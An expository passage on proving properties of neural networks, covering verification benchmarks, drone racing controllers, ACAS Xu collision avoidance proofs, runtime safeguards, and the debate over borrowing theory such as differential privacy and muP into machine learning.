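Specifications are most informative when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. One 2025 benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, covers networks that predict a component's remaining life from sensor readings. Some of its specifications require the predicted life to fall when a reading gets worse. Another benchmark tests whether a network that manages a power grid keeps violations of the grid's physical limits within a tolerance. Networks inside feedback loops have a separate competition, which Sasaki describes as complementary to this one.

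Earlier versions of the specification format could not express many useful properties. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, allows specifications that compare two runs of the same network or the outputs of two different networks. An engineer could use it to state that a larger input must never give a smaller output, or that a compressed network must give nearly the same answers as the original. All the main benchmarks were available in the new format that year.

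### Language models

Proofs about language have so far covered small networks or small parts of larger systems. For example, the competition includes two sentence classifiers, one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and another that deals with medical questions. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the benchmark reduces the list to 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights assigns the label. To build a specification, researchers generated variants of a sentence with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. They took the smallest box containing all the resulting points and required the classifier to give every point in the box the same label.

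The proof covers the box and the small classifier, but not Sentence-BERT. If a user rephrases the question and its embedding falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. α,β-CROWN refuted 60 per cent of these properties in 2025, but the counts alone don't show how many of the counterexamples a user could type.

Researchers have also verified small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues certified classifiers with up to 12 layers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, against small changes to the numbers that represent a word. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee, lower limits on accuracy over all possible inputs, for much smaller transformers trained to pick out the largest of several numbers. This was feasible because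 the task has a complete specification.

Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a method from September 2026 intended to verify large GPT models. In their own competition, the transformers for classifying whole images had at most 76,000 weights, while Chinchilla had about 900,000 times as many.

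## Proven and learned controllers on the same tasks

Unlike a classifier's mistake, a controller's mistake changes the situation the controller faces next, so researchers have to compare learned and conventional controllers by letting each run the same machine.

### A drone race

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared controllers on a small racing drone that has to fly through seven gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. They chose two methods from optimal control, which computes actions from a mathematical model of the machine. Trajectory tracking spends hours computing the fastest flight beforehand, then uses model predictive control to keep the drone on that schedule. Contouring control follows a path without a schedule, and at each step weighs progress along the path against distance from it.

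The learned controller is a network with two layers of 256 units. Its inputs are the drone's velocity and orientation and the relative positions of the corners of the next two gates. It outputs a total thrust and three turning rates, which a faster conventional controller carries out. The researchers trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, with this reward at each step:

reward = reduction in distance to the next gate's centre − 0.01 × turning rate

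A collision cost 10 points and finishing earned 10.

All three designs relied on the same simple drone model. The researchers tested them in a simulator based on that model, with thrust and drag varied at random, then in a more realistic simulator and on a real drone. In simulation each controller started from 50 random positions. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful runs:

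| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method in the simple simulator when it worked. But the fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections. A real drone using this method crashed right after launch.

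### Why the network won

Song and colleagues considered two explanations, that reinforcement learning might be a better optimiser or that it might have a better objective. To test the first, they trained a network to follow the same scheduled path used in trajectory tracking, with the same penalties for deviation. Model predictive control, the optimal control method, followed the path more closely than the network did. Both methods flew the lap in 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator but failed in the realistic one.

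They then used one training algorithm for both objectives, without varying thrust or drag during training. In the realistic simulator, the network rewarded for progress towards the gates passed all of them, while the network trained to follow the path failed. This is good evidence that the objective made the difference. The path objective penalises a drone that has fallen behind schedule for not being at a point it can no longer reach. The gate reward lets the drone take any route through the gate, and the network learned during training to keep away from the gate's edges.

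The race's implications for guarantees are less clear. The proofs for model predictive control assume an accurate model and suitable conditions at the end of each plan, and the guarantees of convex optimisation also require a convex problem. A drone's motion is nonlinear, so its planning problem isn't convex, and Song and colleagues note that this causes difficulties for both stability theory and the solver. They cite no stability proof for either baseline. Even a proof for the simple model would not have covered the real drone's battery, whose voltage drops at high speed, reducing thrust.

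The two controllers that the network beat had no guarantees at the limit of flight, although controllers of their type have guarantees in easier conditions. The study also did not include a robust controller, which is designed for a range of models. The network could train on varied thrust and drag, whereas the other two controllers planned with one fixed model.

The conventional methods can fly reliably at lower speeds. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with a reduced thrust limit completed every run, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control, tuned by an expert for reliability, took 5.8 seconds. Those laps are 14 and 8 per cent slower than the network's 5.35 seconds. The network is the better choice for a race, but it fails in 15 per cent of runs, so someone delivering medicine might prefer the slower method that completed every run.

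With a more powerful drone, the learned controller flew 15 laps without a failure and reached 108 km/h. If the laps were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It beat three professional pilots, including a former world champion, though it had lower latency than they did and a motion-capture system that located the drone almost perfectly.

### Walking robots

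The two approaches have worked well together on legged robots. In *Imitating and Finetuning Model Predictive Control for Robust and Symmetric Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Youm, Jung and colleagues (2023) built a predictive controller for a four-legged robot, trained a network to imitate it, and then improved the network by reinforcement learning on harder ground. The network did significantly better than the predictive controller on rough and slippery terrain and on conveyor belts. Its gaits were also more symmetric and used less energy than those produced by reinforcement learning from scratch, and the method needed little reward design.

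Kovalev, Shkromada and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining model-predictive control and predictive reinforcement learning for stable quadrupedal robot locomotion* that their combined controller kept a robot walking stably with short planning horizons at which an ordinary predictive controller failed. This shows that learning can save some of the computation that longer plans require, but not that the combination would beat a controller that plans further ahead, since short horizons are a known weakness of predictive control.

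### Compressing a collision avoidance table

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A state consists of the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers calculated a score for every advisory in every state and stored the scores in a table.

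Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a reduced table with 120 million states and 600 million scores. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, but it had to be below about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified aircraft computers. They trained a network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage to 2.4 megabytes.

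The usual squared-error loss worked badly, because the two best advisories often have similar scores and a small error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore added a heavier penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. With this penalty, the network chose the same turn as the table in 90 to 94 per cent of the states where the table advises a turn, compared with 72 to 74 per cent before. In simulated encounters, it outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because it smooths out jumps between neighbouring table entries.

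A later version replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states that needed no manoeuvre but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that needed a turn. The tables in this comparison have about 450 million states, so part of the mismatch may come from a difference between versions.

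### Proofs about one decision

These networks became a standard test for verifiers. *Reluplex* (2017) describes an early verifier for ReLU networks and its results on ten properties. The verifier proved that, under stated conditions, none of the 42 networks tested reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Another property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved this property for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

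Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The verifier found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The verifier also used rounded arithmetic, and *Reluplex* acknowledges that this does not guarantee soundness, even though the error was kept small. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) still included the case, as 186 separate problems.

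Each of these properties concerns a single decision, but collision avoidance is a property of the closed loop. When the aircraft turns in response to an advisory, the angles and distance are different a second later, which affects the next advisory. Proving that the two aircraft never collide therefore requires a model of how both move.

### Unsafe encounters in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove this under the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

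Their method works backwards from every possible near collision. For each possible advisory, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeps only the positions in which the networks would have given that advisory, and then goes back another second. If no positions remain, that collision can't happen. If some chain of positions leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an unsafe encounter exists.

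Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before passing it to a network, to keep the number of cases finite. The verifier then only has to run the network on grid points, so the network's size and design hardly matter. When the method found an unsafe encounter in the rounded system, they replayed it with the original networks and made the grid finer if the replay was safe.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it. In another, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but a near collision still followed. A property that requires a turn in such a situation could hold at every step without preventing the near collision.

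Random simulation is much less likely to find these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical distance changed as well, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. In 150 million such simulations, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in an unsafe case, but the backward search found an unsafe case at 964 feet per second.

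Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers less than a fifth of the permitted speed range and applies to the version of the controller that rounds its inputs. Engineers could install that version, though its advice would be slightly worse.

The networks in this study came from an early prototype. Bak and Tran didn't test the original table, so it isn't clear whether compression caused the unsafe encounters. Boniol and colleagues have since compressed the tables without approximation, using binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that store identical branches only once. One table with nearly 90 million states became a diagram with 483,638 nodes. This avoids the networks' approximation errors, but any unsafe closed-loop behavior of the original table would remain.

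### How far closed-loop proofs reach

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards. They calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then use that set as the starting point for the next step. If none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region, the safety property holds.

The difficulty is that the sets tend to grow. For example, if the next x is 1.2x + u and the controller sets u = −0.7x, then x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, a crude verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets −1.2 to 1.2 for 1.2x and −0.7 to 0.7 for u, so its range for the next x is −1.9 to 1.9. After ten steps its range is about ±613, while the true range is about ±0.001. Better verifiers track how u depends on x, but smaller errors of this kind still accumulate.

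An annual competition measures progress on such problems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a round with five tools and 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, used the same benchmarks with four returning tools. Some benchmarks have several cases, and not every tool attempted all of them. In 2026 the tools reported:

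| Tool | Cases reported | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

These results are essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster. It took 14 minutes on one double-pendulum controller, down from 40.

The systems are small. No network has more than about a thousand units or five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs. One of the larger cases is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which must reach a target height and stay there for the rest of a five-second run. CORA proved this in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes, while JuliaReach could prove it only for a much smaller range of starting states. Some of the other successful proofs also cover only part of the benchmark's starting states. For a pole balanced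 on a cart, CORA's proof covers 40 per cent of the range in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of the starting states by volume.

None of the tools solved a spacecraft docking problem in either year. The spacecraft's speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target, which makes the proof difficult. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew too large to be useful.

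Training a controller for provability can also make it faster to verify. Two controllers steer a simulated robot around an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

The competition also shows that verification results depend on the system model. Three of the tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a target range on time, but immrax found that it doesn't. The three tools assumed that the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, as the benchmark specifies, while immrax assumed continuous updates. Similarly, in a vertical version of the collision avoidance problem, one starting condition was safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations and unsafe if the pilot always chose the worst.

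### Training a controller with its proof

Researchers can train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, a quantity that must fall at every step, instead of verifying the controller after it is finished. In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao published a method that alternates between training and checking. A network represents V, and training adjusts both V and the controller until V falls from every sampled state. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where V doesn't fall. If it finds one, training resumes with that state added to the samples.

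For example, suppose the system is next x = 1.2x + u, V is x², and the controller outputs u = −0.5 at x = 3. The next state is 3.1, so V rises from 9 to 9.61. The verifier returns x = 3, and training pushes the controller towards a stronger correction there.

A successful check guarantees safety only for states in a set of the form V ≤ c that fits entirely inside the checked region. A state that starts in such a set can't leave, because V would have to rise. Other states in the region may leave it. In the earlier system, next x = 0.5x + 2y, next y = 0.5y, and V = x² + 10y². If researchers check only states with x and y between −1 and 1, V falls everywhere except at the target, but (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), outside the region. The set V ≤ 1 fits inside the region, so the guarantee covers it. States very close to the target need separate treatment, because V falls by so little there that rounding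 and loose bounds can hide the decrease.

Within that set, the guarantee is as strong as for a conventional controller and depends on the system model in the same way. The networks are still tiny, such as the 275-weight quadrotor controller in the 2025 verification competition.

### A safeguard that corrects actions

A runtime safeguard leaves the network unverified and checks each action before the machine carries it out. One common design uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in states that count as safe and negative elsewhere. The safeguard accepts an action only if

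h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(x)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. When the network proposes an action that breaks the condition, the safeguard replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it. For many systems this is a small convex problem that a computer can solve at every step.

Suppose x must not exceed 4 in a system where the next x is 1.2x + u, with u between −1 and 1. Then h = 4 − x works. If γ = 0.5 and x = 3, then h = 1 and must be at least 0.5 after the step. The next x can therefore be at most 3.5, which requires u ≤ −0.1. If the network outputs u = 0.4, which would take x to the limit of 4, the safeguard changes it to −0.1.

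A smaller γ makes the safeguard stricter. With γ = 0.1, the next x could be at most 3.1, so the safeguard would require u ≤ −0.5. It would intervene earlier and more often, including in many situations the network would have handled safely.

The safeguard needs an acceptable action in every safe state. If the limit on x were 6, h = 6 − x would not work. At x = 5.8 the next state has to be at most 5.9, but even u = −1 leads to 5.96. Somebody has to prove beforehand that an acceptable action always exists, and for complicated machines that is the hard part. The safeguard also depends on an accurate system model. If the true multiplier is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the corrected action takes x from 3 to 3.8. On the next step the safeguard permits u = −0.66, which takes x to 4.28, past the limit.

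The guarantee covers only the limit, so a drone with a perfect safeguard might never reach a gate. But the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or training, which makes this approach attractive for large networks. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes using control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

In collision avoidance, engineers guard against a network's errors by keeping the parts of the original table where the network is unreliable and using the table's advice there. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies these "safety nets" for open-source networks modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. Boniol and colleagues object that storing parts of the table uses up some of the memory saved by compression. A safety net also can't correct mistakes in the table, because it only makes the network's advice match the table's.

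### A learned planner above a conventional controller

Engineers can also let a network make the high-level decisions and leave the individual actions to a conventional controller. Song and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Agile Robotics*, describe such a system for flying a drone through fast-moving gates. A learned component chooses variables that are hard to optimise along with everything else, and model predictive control computes the commands. The system worked in simulation and in real flight, but Song and Scaramuzza offer no proof for the combined system.

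If the lower controller has a proof, part of it can still hold when a network sets the targets. Whenever the controller finds a plan, it stays within the limits on thrust and position, whatever the target. The proof that it will always find a plan may fail when the target changes, because it relies on reusing the end of the previous plan, which may not lead to the new target. The stability proof may also fail, because it requires the cost of the best plan to fall at every step, and a change of target can raise it.

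A simple remedy is to accept a new target only if the controller can find a complete plan for it, and otherwise keep the old one. The system then stays within its limits under the usual assumptions about the model. To show that it settles, engineers also have to assume that the network eventually stops changing the target. The proof doesn't cover whether the target is sensible, so the controller will fly the drone safely to the wrong gate if the network sets that gate as the target.

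## Should machine learning borrow theory from other disciplines?

A runtime safeguard applies control theory to a learned system from the outside, without explaining the network. Researchers have argued for years about whether theory from other fields should also shape how people design and train networks.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. The paper introduced a fast way to fit certain models by convex optimisation, with a proof of how accurate its approximation was. Rahimi complained in his speech that machine learning had since become alchemy, a stock of tricks that work without anyone knowing why. Synced (2017) reports that he was concerned because machine learning systems were starting to influence health care and elections. He wanted them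 to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. In his view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complex ones only once they have practical importance. He likened attacking a successful field because its theory lagged to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, who founded thermodynamics.

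Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He thought the problem was that researchers discuss whole models at once, which makes the field look like magic to newcomers. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks, and praised people who build working systems by intuition. Recht (2017) added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that he and Rahimi mainly meant better experiments when they called for rigour, like those physicists run to isolate a cause, and that "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort.

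The two sides disagreed less than the word "insulting" suggests. In an abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's meeting *Deep Learning* (2019), LeCun calls trial and error legitimate but inefficient and asks for an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning, though he expects general theories to have limited practical use. The "alchemy" label also remained in use, and in *Is this really science?*, Kolter (2024) offers "a lukewarm defense of alchemy".

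### What the case for borrowing assumes

The claim that borrowed theory would make learned systems more reliable rests on four premises:

1. Learned systems are unreliable largely because people don't understand how they work.
2. Other disciplines have theory that addresses the problem.
3. The assumptions of that theory hold closely enough for networks.
4. The gain is worth more than whatever people give up by keeping to methods they can analyse.

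Some failures are ordinary software bugs, unrelated to how well anyone understands learning. In one example from Rahimi's talk, a training run broke after a small change in how the computer rounded numbers. Recht later reported that the change had rounded Adam's β₂ from 0.999 to 1. With β₂ = 1, gradients no longer affect the running average v, so it stays at its starting value of zero and the update divides by zero. Recht stood by the other examples, in which adding numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different weights. Understanding learning also helps with bugs, because a developer who doesn't know what a correct run should look like may not notice a faulty one.

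Borrowing theory is also useless if the theory addresses a different question. Classical convergence theory is mostly about convex losses, and the simplest generalisation bounds are vacuous for neural networks. Recht proposed borrowing a way of working instead of theorems. According to an article that Awesome Capital (2018) reposted, he thinks AI should learn from physicists, who often shrink a problem to a toy version and devise simple experiments on it. Fields have also borrowed theorems from one another. Nancy Leveson's paper on steam engines and software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), gives the example of parsers, the programs that work out the structure of source code. Programmers used to write a new parser for each compiler, until the theory of formal grammars, which owes much to linguistics, let them generate parsers automatically.

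Theory may not be worth having if people must give up methods that work better to get it. Recht wrote that he and Rahimi wanted more justification and weren't asking the field to invent less or slow down. That answers the objection to their proposal, but a regulator deciding whether to accept only components that come with proofs still faces it, because that rule would exclude most networks.

Whether a theory's assumptions hold for networks depends on the theory, and the results so far vary a great deal.

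### A definition of privacy from cryptography

Language models can repeat passages from their training text, including names and phone numbers. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, several of them cryptographers, had proposed a suitable guarantee in 2006 for statistics drawn from databases. Applied to training, differential privacy compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of networks that training might produce,

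P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A small ε means the finished network reveals little about whether a particular example was in the training data. With ε = 0.1, including the example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 11 per cent. With ε = 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000. The other number, δ, is a tiny allowance for exceptions to these limits.

In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues showed how to train neural networks with differential privacy. At each step, the computer calculates a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the batch size and uses the result to update the network's weights. One example can therefore move the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. The rest of the proof adds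 up the privacy lost over all the steps.

The only property of the gradients this proof uses is their maximum length, which the training code enforces by shortening any that exceed it. The proof doesn't need the loss to be convex or the training to converge. By contrast, a proof that an aircraft is stable has to assume something about how the aircraft behaves, which the proof's user can't enforce in the same way.

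The noise reduces accuracy. On MNIST, Abadi's team reached 97 per cent with ε = 8, 95 per cent with ε = 2 and 90 per cent with ε = 0.5, compared with 98.3 per cent without differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-weight language model from Google, the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its ε is 2 for any single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences gets less protection. The researchers detected no memorised training text, but they acknowledge that privately trained models still perform worse. Google compared VaultGemma's quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

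This guarantee is reasonably close to the leakage measured in practice, unlike the simplest generalisation bounds. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, attacked networks with a proven limit of ε = 10 and measured leakage equivalent to ε = 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. They chose the worst starting weights they could construct, which the proof allows, so an ordinary attacker would learn less. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that the proof protects against someone who holds the weights, while many deployed language models reveal only their outputs. Developers of such models may therefore be giving up accuracy to prevent an attack that nobody can carry out.

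The proof also covers the method but not the code that implements it. To audit an implementation, researchers train many networks with and without one chosen example and try to tell the two groups apart. If they flag 16 per cent of the networks trained with the example and 1 per cent of the others, the ratio is 16, and ε must be at least about ln 16, or 2.8. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) reports an audit of a published implementation with a claimed ε of 0.21, which allows a ratio of only 1.23. The audit showed that ε was above 2.79, with about a one-in-a-billion chance of error.

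The likely cause, as *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) explains, was dividing each gradient by the batch size before shortening it to the limit C, instead of after. Suppose the batch has 100 examples, C is 1 and one gradient has length 50. The correct procedure shortens the gradient to 1 and then divides by 100, so it contributes 0.01 to the average. The faulty version divides first, which gives 0.5. This is already below the limit, so the gradient isn't shortened and contributes 50 times as much as the noise can hide.

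Such mistakes are common enough that *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) calls the method "notoriously difficult" to implement. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) shows that wrongly scaled noise in a synthetic data generator can make the true ε about twice the claimed one. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reports bugs in widely used libraries. One routine let a single record change its result by more than the declared limit. Another selected an option privately but then used that option's exact private score to decide what to do next. An audit can expose a violation but can't prove that none exists. Machine-checked code such as SampCert can provide that proof for the part of the program it covers.

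### Settings that carry over to wider networks

The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, is a rule for changing a network's settings as its width, the number of units in each layer, increases. Under the usual conventions, the best step size falls as width increases, so a step size that suits a small model is too big for a large one.

A unit in a layer of width n adds up n products of a weight and an input. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel and the sum grows only like √n. Starting with weights of about 1/√n therefore keeps the sum about the same size at any width. During a training step, however, gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, so the n small changes add up without cancelling. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly the step size. If the inputs are around 1 and the step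 size is 0.001, one step changes the sum by 0.1 when the width is 100, but by 10 when the width is 10,000. Dividing the step size by 100 for the wider layer brings the change back to 0.1.

The output layer needs smaller starting weights, of about 1/n instead of 1/√n. Suppose a step shifts each of 10,000 hidden values by about 1 in the direction that most affects the output. With weights of 1/√n, or 0.01, the output changes by 100, which is far too much. The step size then has to be so small that the hidden values barely move, and the network can only recombine the features it started with. With weights of 1/n, the output changes by 1 and the hidden values can adapt. Simon and colleagues report a proof that every workable way of scaling with width leads to one of these two regimes, and µP is the scaling that lets features change.

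The reasoning comes from statistical physics, which treats a gas as having infinitely many particles because this simplifies the equations and they still describe a real gas well. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used µP to transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once, and the large model beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of that size. Since GPT-3's published settings are a weak baseline, the experiment is better evidence about how much computation tuning takes than about the quality of the resulting model.

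µP predicts how the best step size changes with width but not what it is, so somebody still has to find it by trial and error on the small model. No real network is infinitely wide, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why the transfer works at ordinary widths. Extending the rule to depth has proved harder. Theorists can get a stable limit by dividing each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by its square root, but the two choices produce different networks and it isn't clear which matters more. Developers can at least test the prediction cheaply, by training at several small widths and checking that the best step size stays the same.

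### Optimisers as feedback loops

Recht also borrowed from control theory. His 2016 paper with the control theorists Laurent Lessard and Andrew Packard treats an optimiser as a controller and the function it minimises as a system that the designer knows only roughly. Safari Books Online's interview *Benjamin Recht* mentions the paper.

If a function of one variable has its minimum at zero and a curvature that always lies between 1 and 25, its slope at x is a·x for some a between 1 and 25, which can vary with x. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With η = 1/13, the multiplier lies between −12/13 and 12/13 for every such function, so each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by at least 7.7 per cent. Robust control uses the same argument for an actuator of uncertain strength.

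Many optimisers also have momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous movement to each step. There is then no single multiplier, so the three researchers had a computer search for a Lyapunov function instead. That search is a small convex problem, and a solution proves a convergence rate. The approach also helped expose a failure. For quadratic functions with curvatures between 1 and 25, the best settings are η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, and in the long run they shrink the distance by about a third per step. But consider a function with these slopes:

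| Position | Slope |
|---|---|
| x below 1 | 25x |
| x from 1 to 2 | x + 24 |
| x above 2 | 25x − 24 |

The function is convex, and its curvature is always 1 or 25. With the same settings, x still cycles forever through about 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12 from some starting points.

These rates assume that the curvature never falls below some positive number. A network's loss doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't apply, but momentum still works well in network training. The method is more useful for convex problems, such as those a flight computer solves.

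### A popular explanation that failed a test

Batch normalisation takes the values of each unit in a network across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Two learned numbers then rescale and shift the result. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 and reported that, with it, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

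The original explanation of batch normalisation adapted an idea from statistics called covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. As the early layers of a network learn, the distribution of inputs to later layers keeps changing. Normalising was supposed to help by keeping that distribution steady.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They added random noise after each normalising step and changed the noise's mean and spread every time. The network still trained about as well as with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than without it, so steady inputs can't be the main reason the method works. The researchers proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the slope at one point remains a good guide over a longer step.

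Rahimi had used batch normalisation as an example in his talk. Recht explained in an addendum that Rahimi had accidentally left out a sentence praising how well it works in practice. The accepted explanation of why the method works was wrong, which did little harm to the engineers who used it. But that explanation would have been a poor basis for predicting when the method might fail, and a simple experiment of the sort Rahimi had asked for refuted it.

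### Looking where the light is

LeCun's most serious charge was that a preference for theory had already done damage. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because non-convex losses did not guarantee convergence. They had worked on "provable" convex methods instead. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

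Convex methods offered accuracy as well as guarantees. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf used support vector machines, the leading convex method, to reach an error of 0.56 per cent on MNIST. The best network that LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 had an error of 0.7 per cent. Patrice Simard and colleagues retook the lead for networks in 2003, with 0.4 per cent, but such small differences were unlikely to convert many people. The decisive result came in 2012, when a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs left the right label out of its top five guesses only about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. A field that allowed only provable methods would have missed this, so LeCun is right that such a rule can hold a field back a great deal, and the loss would have been hard to foresee.

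Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* accepts his point for anyone with a practical goal. But someone who wants to understand the subject can sensibly start with the cases that existing theory can handle and then extend the theory to others. µP developed this way, since theorists first analysed networks with a single hidden layer and only later networks of any depth.

*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* argues that researchers now dismiss ideas that don't produce top benchmark scores, just as they once dismissed ideas without convergence proofs. When its author criticised the theory behind scheduled sampling, a way of training networks to generate sequences, people replied that the method had won a competition. He considers such evidence weak because developers run many experiments and report the best one. He is willing to use methods that lack a theory, provided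 they are evaluated carefully.

### More computation instead of more insight

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a different warning from the history of AI, that building researchers' knowledge of a task into a program helps in the short term, but general methods that can use more computation eventually do better. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton concludes that effort should go into search and learning, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

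His argument is against building knowledge of the task into a model, such as how a strong player thinks or the rules of grammar. It doesn't apply to theory about training, such as a rule for choosing the step size. µP and scaling laws contain no knowledge of language, and they make it easier to use more computation well.

The games are favourable cases for other reasons too. The rules of chess are an exact system model, winning is an exact specification, and a program can lose a million practice games without harm. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks within what bounds the lesson holds. Landing a rocket is probably near the edge of those bounds. Engineers can train a controller in simulation, as the drone racers did, but extra computation won't correct an error in the simulator. Sutton's evidence is also about performance rather than guarantees, since a chess program can be champion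 without winning every game.

### Steam boilers

The steam engine, one of LeCun's examples, did come before the theory that explained it. Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Carnot published his theory in 1824. Leveson notes, though, that Watt was unusual among early engine builders in knowing scientists who studied heat, including Joseph Black, who discovered latent heat.

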